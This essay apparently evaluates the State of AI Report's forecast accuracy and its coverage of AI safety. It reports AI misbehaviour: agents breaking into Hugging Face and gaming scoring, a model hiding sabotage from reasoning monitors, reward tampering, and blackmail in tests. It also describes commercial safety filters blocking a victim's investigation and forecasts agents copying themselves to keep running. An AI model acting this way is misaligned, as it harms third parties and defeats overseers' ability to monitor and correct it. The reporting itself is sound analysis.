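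- Also in 2023, he forecast that financial institutions would launch debt funds to pay for AI chips in place of venture capital. He graded this a miss.

Four forecasts are too few to show much, and the label leaves out many others that depended on money. Of the 69 forecasts, 17 depended on a funding round, an acquisition, a listing or a company's market value. Seven of these were hits, two were partials and eight were misses, a success rate of 47 percent if partials count as half. The count is rough because some forecasts are hard to classify, but it supports the authors' own view that they predict technology better than deals.

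The worst recent miss shows why deals are harder to forecast and why rising investment doesn't prove demand. In 2024 Benaich and Chalmers expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off because companies would struggle to find a product that customers wanted. Instead, it roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. One company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. The State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says that the doubts about the product may still prove right, but that investors paid long before the evidence arrived.

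Other forecasts were early. In 2023 Benaich predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. In 2024 he graded this a miss but said he would "give it another year", and according to the accuracy page, the forecast has since come true. The grade was still correct, because the forecast had a one-year deadline and an investor who acts a year too early can lose money.

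The 2020 forecast that Nvidia wouldn't complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm is one of the report's best-known successes. The 2021 report graded it a hit while regulators were still investigating the deal, which Nvidia and Arm's owner, SoftBank, abandoned in February 2022. The grade was fair at the time because the forecast required only that the deal remain incomplete, but the later collapse made the forecast look bolder than it was.

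### Five disputed grades

The scorecard counts the forecast about chip debt funds as a miss because there was "no debt route yet", but CoreWeave had reportedly already borrowed against its AI chips. A loan to one company is not a fund, so the miss may be right even if the reason is wrong. If anything, Benaich scored himself harshly.

In 2023 Benaich forecast that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for inference (running trained models). The scorecard now reads "acquires or builds", and according to a note, the 2024 deck broadened the wording. This change breaks the rule against edits. The scorecard counts the forecast as a hit because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly raising huge sums and large cloud companies were designing their own chips. Neither is an acquisition, so the forecast should be a miss under the original wording.

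**Alignment funding.** In 2022 Benaich and Hogarth forecast that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", which work on making AI systems do what people intend. They counted Anthropic as one. The scorecard cites Anthropic's funding of up to $4 billion in September 2023, but the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* cites a $450 million round from that May. The discrepancy is careless but doesn't affect the result, since both rounds fell within the year and passed the threshold. The larger problem is that Anthropic is a poor example of a dedicated alignment organization, because it also builds and sells frontier models. The 2025 launch essay itself compared the budgets of safety organizations with those of frontier labs, as if they were separate groups.

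In 2025 Benaich forecast that a major lab would return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the US administration. The scorecard counts this as a hit. It first cites a release by Poolside, without mentioning that Air Street holds a stake in the company. It also cites an Nvidia model and a promise from a lab called Reflection. The Nvidia release means the grade doesn't depend on Poolside alone, but none of the three examples shows that a lab acted to please the administration, so a partial grade would have been safer.

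Benaich also forecast that opposition to data centers would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. In a Gallup survey he cites, 71 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area, and critics of data centers won primaries. But he published his grade of "partial" on October 8, about a month before the November elections. The forecast belonged in the scorecard's category for open forecasts until the election results were known.

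Generous grading has improved the record only a little. Changing the chip-company and alignment hits to misses, and the open-model hit to a partial, would leave 30 hits, 14 partials and 25 misses. The strict hit rate would fall from 48 to 43 percent, and the half-credit rate from 57 to 54 percent.

### How difficult the forecasts were

The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of their forecasts concern unlikely events, and "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". This is reasonable, since being right half the time about events with a 10 percent chance would be remarkable.

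The best outside check comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which asked how many of the eight forecasts in the 2020 edition Benaich and Hogarth would later judge true. In *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), the median answer from 31 forecasters was about four, slightly below the actual result of five. The forecasters therefore gave the predictions roughly even odds on average, which doesn't fit the claim that most of the events were unlikely, at least in 2020. The comparison is imperfect because Metaculus users were also guessing how generously Benaich and Hogarth would grade, and one year is a small sample.

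The State of AI Report also made five forecasts that little would change. It predicted that deep learning would remain dominant, self-driving cars would stay largely in research, Nvidia would not complete the Arm deal, global AI governance would make little progress, and Nvidia's rivals would fail to weaken its position. Four of these forecasts were correct and one was partly correct. Without them, the strict hit rate is 45 percent.

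The State of AI Report's other, stronger defense is that it publishes its reasons. Anyone can download every forecast with its grade and explanation. The scorecard includes the note about the altered chip forecast and the evidence from Poolside, so readers who disagree with a grade can recalculate the score.

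## How the report presents AI safety

In its scorecard, the State of AI Report classes only four of the 69 forecasts graded so far as safety forecasts, and none of those four came from the 2020, 2021, 2023 or 2024 editions. By contrast, three of the nine new forecasts in the 2026 edition are about safety.

The report's slides on safety changed before its forecasts did. Over the years, Benaich has included more and more evidence that AI systems can behave dangerously, some of it embarrassing for the companies that build them. His position as an investor shows more clearly in the remedies he favors than in the evidence he leaves out.

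### The first safety section

In 2021, a year before they gave safety its own section, Benaich and Hogarth counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers at seven leading organizations.

The safety slides in the State of AI Report (2022) open with warnings from Alan Turing and other computing pioneers that machines might escape human control. The slides also cite a survey in which nearly 40 percent of language-processing researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Benaich and Hogarth called AI safety "extremely neglected".

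One slide describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which AI agents learned to reach a coin at the end of each level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still dodged obstacles, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had learned the wrong goal, and nobody could have noticed during training because the coin was always at the end.

The edition's best-known safety figure covers different groups in the launch post and on the slide. In the post, *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) wrote that about 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, up from under 100 the year before. The slide gives 300 as the number of people working full-time on AI safety, without limiting it to large labs, and mentions several new non-profits beside it. Some of the apparent tripling may therefore come from counting more kinds of employer.

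The State of AI Report found that all investment and donations for AI safety came to less than DeepMind's operating costs in 2018. Its safety total included the money raised by Anthropic, a doubtful choice for the same reason as in the report's alignment-funding forecast. Leaving Anthropic out would have widened the gap and strengthened the report's point.

### Hogarth's departure and the public debate

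In April 2023 Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He argued that a few companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control, with too little democratic oversight, and that governments should step in. That June the British government appointed him chair of its new AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute.

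The next edition came out without him, but its coverage of safety did not shrink. The firm's launch essay, Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (2023), recalled that past editions had warned of big labs neglecting safety. The State of AI Report (2023) covers the open letter, signed by 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It also covers a milder statement on extinction risk signed by the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

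A full slide then covers the skeptics. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it premature to discuss making AI safe before anyone could design a system as clever as a dog. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked what evidence would falsify the argument for extinction risk. Other critics, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, argued that the debate distracted from harms companies were already causing. In TIME, Perrigo (2023) highlighted the edition's finding that governments had made little concrete progress on regulation while safety rose up the global agenda.

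The tone changed more clearly in 2024. Air Street Press' launch essay, *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), described a "massive vibe shift" in which existential risk had "taken a back seat" as companies tried to commercialize their models. On its website, the State of AI Report (2024) also linked the cooler debate to the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts* (2024) explained the firm's thinking in more detail. Governments had begun to take safety seriously, and leading labs were giving official institutes early access to their models. Most predictions of dangerous capabilities had not come true. Labs also needed to make money, and new rules would make it harder to raise funds while their business models were unproven. With Donald Trump returning to the White House, it was a bad time for a company to look opposed to faster American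 progress.

The essay added that much of the new safety research "just … isn't that scary". The 2024 slides partly support this. In an Anthropic experiment on whether models would tamper with their own training, the worst behavior appeared in only 45 of 32,768 trials, even though the researchers had tried to encourage it. But at that rate, about one in 730, a company that ran an agent a million times would expect nearly 1,400 cases, which is a practical problem. The essay also judged AI agents "too brittle" for many sophisticated malicious uses. That was reasonable in 2024 but out of date less than two years later.

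Hogarth's absence may have contributed to the change, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. The 2022 report thanked another researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, for particular help with safety, and by 2024 Benaich was working with Chalmers, a former policy adviser. The political climate had also changed. The volume of safety coverage did not fall, since Air Street Press described the 2024 safety section as its longest yet.

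### Safety budgets in the 2025 edition

By 2025 the emphasis had moved from arguments about extinction to behavior that researchers could test. Benaich notes, for example, that in one study people could catch a model cheating by reading its written reasoning, but that training a model against this kind of monitoring could teach it to hide its intentions.

In the launch essay, Air Street Press wrote that the 11 major US safety organizations would spend $133 million in 2025, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". The comparison holds only if the labs spend more than $48.5 billion a year.

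OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, or about $93 million a day, according to the audited documents that Zitron reported. That is less than the amount in the claim, but the claim is plausible for the labs together, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the rest would only have needed to spend another $14.5 billion between them. Benaich's summary of the edition is worded more safely, saying that leading labs "collectively" spend this much. However, investors often use "burn" to mean spending minus revenue. By that definition, OpenAI's share falls to about $21 billion and the claim becomes harder to defend.

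The comparison also omits the labs' own safety teams and government institutes, so it is best read as a measure of how little money outside groups have to check the labs' work. That conclusion would hold even if the labs spent half as much per day.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Benaich takes the details from OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran code on 41 of the machines or processes running the live platform, gained access to credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private repositories.

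The research groups METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. Some agents recognized that using the attack to cheat the scoring system was unethical and outside their remit, but took part anyway. Benaich bluntly describes OpenAI's failure as "a massive coordinated agent attack on another organization".

Benaich concludes that a badly specified objective can cause harm far beyond the original task when agents can reach live systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained traces of the attack. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights. Benaich therefore wants frontier labs to make defensive capabilities reliably available to customers.

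This is a sensible request, since a filter that can't distinguish a victim from an attacker leaves the victim worse off. But it addresses what happens after a break-in. Better defensive tools might have limited the damage but wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agents inside the test. Keeping them there would have required stronger isolation, a check that the tasks were possible, or someone ready to stop the agents. Benaich doesn't call for any of these in his launch text.

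Benaich argues for better monitoring and says it must track what agents do. He cites OpenAI's sabotage tests, in which GPT-6 Astra hid harmful side tasks more successfully than earlier models when monitors could see only its reasoning. When monitors could also see its actions, it almost never evaded them.

Benaich also reports deliberate misuse, including a group in northern Yemen that used Anthropic's Claude to help develop weapons software, though the group's test apparently failed. His main good news is an Anthropic experiment in which training a model on explanations of the company's principles reduced its rate of blackmail in fictional test scenarios from 65 to 19 percent. He cautions that nobody has established whether the improvement holds in real use.

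### Slowing down and AI that builds AI

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, and Anthropic described pauses and rollbacks in selected research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and employees of several labs then called for slower progress and international coordination. Benaich reports that the labs' leaders disagree about outside evaluation and how much discretion each company should keep. He asks who could require a pause, what would allow work to restart and how anyone would verify compliance.

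These are the right questions, but he doesn't answer them beyond "It won't be easy." He is much more definite about cyberdefense products from the labs, saying, "I don't see any other way around this."

Benaich writes that AI research done by AI is the branch of AI research he is "most excited about". Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's measured model development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to the company's internal index. Humans set the tasks and supervised the work. Benaich adds that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement.

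Anthropic is more worried. According to *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the company called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development because AI that repeatedly improves itself might be closer than many people believe. Benaich covers the acceleration and the calls to slow down in separate parts of his launch text and doesn't connect them, so a reader could easily miss that the trend he finds exciting is one of the main reasons a leading lab wants that option.

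### The safety forecasts for 2027

The 2026 edition contains three safety forecasts and a fourth that Benaich classes as research. Some are much easier to grade than others.

| Forecast | Difficulty in grading it |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack led by AI steals the full weights of a leading lab's closed model | The lab may not notice the theft or may keep it secret |
| An agent in use copies itself elsewhere and keeps working after its original stops | It is unclear whether the copy needs its own model or can keep using the lab's |
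| US labs launch frontier cyberdefense products | Little, but a lab can make it come true with an announcement |
| "AGI 2027" | It contains no definition, event or threshold |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the lab's restrictions. A forecast of such a theft is a serious warning about the labs' security. The forecast about products, by contrast, covers only whether there will be a response to danger, not whether that response will work.

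"AGI 2027" is the most consequential forecast and the least testable. It does not meet the report's own standard for forecasts, and it is unclear whether its deadline is the next edition, which should appear in October 2027, or the end of that year.

### How far an investor's position explains the account

Air Street's essays are the best evidence that investing shapes the coverage. In the introduction to *Vibe shifts*, Air Street promises lessons for "entrepreneurs and investors", and in its 2025 review Air Street Press looks ahead to "what it will take to deploy AI everywhere". If wide deployment is the goal, products that make AI safer to use are more attractive than limits on building it.

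AI's dangers can also create business. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model raised fears that cybersecurity companies would become irrelevant, Benaich called this "a silly take" because such models create so much demand for defense. His reference page lists security and defense among the sectors Air Street invests in. These investments are only loosely linked to his forecast, though, because the products he expects would come from the frontier labs and might compete with security start-ups.

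The essays tend to judge regulation by its effect on companies. *Vibe shifts* describes SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, as a sweeping measure that would "undoubtedly" have harmed open-source developers. The 2025 launch essay treats the EU's AI Act as a reason Europe is "being left behind", without weighing the harm the law might prevent. In 2026 Benaich wrote that governments were asserting control over AI "despite not owning equity or board control over these companies". Investors think of control this way, but governments regulate airlines and drug companies without owning shares in them.

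Suspicion of government control doesn't always mean opposition to safety limits. Air Street Press' April newsletter, *State of AI* (2026), called the standoff between the Pentagon and Anthropic the defining industry story of the quarter. Anthropic had refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, though the government wanted them gone.

Investor bias is harder to show in the selection of evidence. Benaich's 2025 summary reports that some labs missed their own safety deadlines or quietly abandoned testing protocols, and his 2026 safety coverage begins with OpenAI's worst failure. *Vibe shifts* also rejects the cynical theory that labs talk about safety to win favorable regulation or publicity. Two investors wrote the 2022 edition, which has the strongest warnings.

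Stanford's AI Index is a useful comparison because a university publishes it. Stanford HAI concluded in 2026 that work on responsible AI was "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". Benaich similarly describes weak outside checks and fast-improving models. Stanford gives more attention to privacy and to whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable. Benaich's 2026 forecasts address liability only for purchases made by AI agents.

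The two also describe government safety institutes differently. Air Street Press wrote in 2025 that the institutes' international network "has collapsed", while Stanford found that more countries had opened institutes. Both can be true, because countries can open new institutes while the United States stops attending joint meetings. But someone who read only the launch essay would probably think that governments were giving up on AI safety. Stanford has its own link to the industry, since Stanford HAI lists Anthropic's Jack Clark on the index's steering committee.
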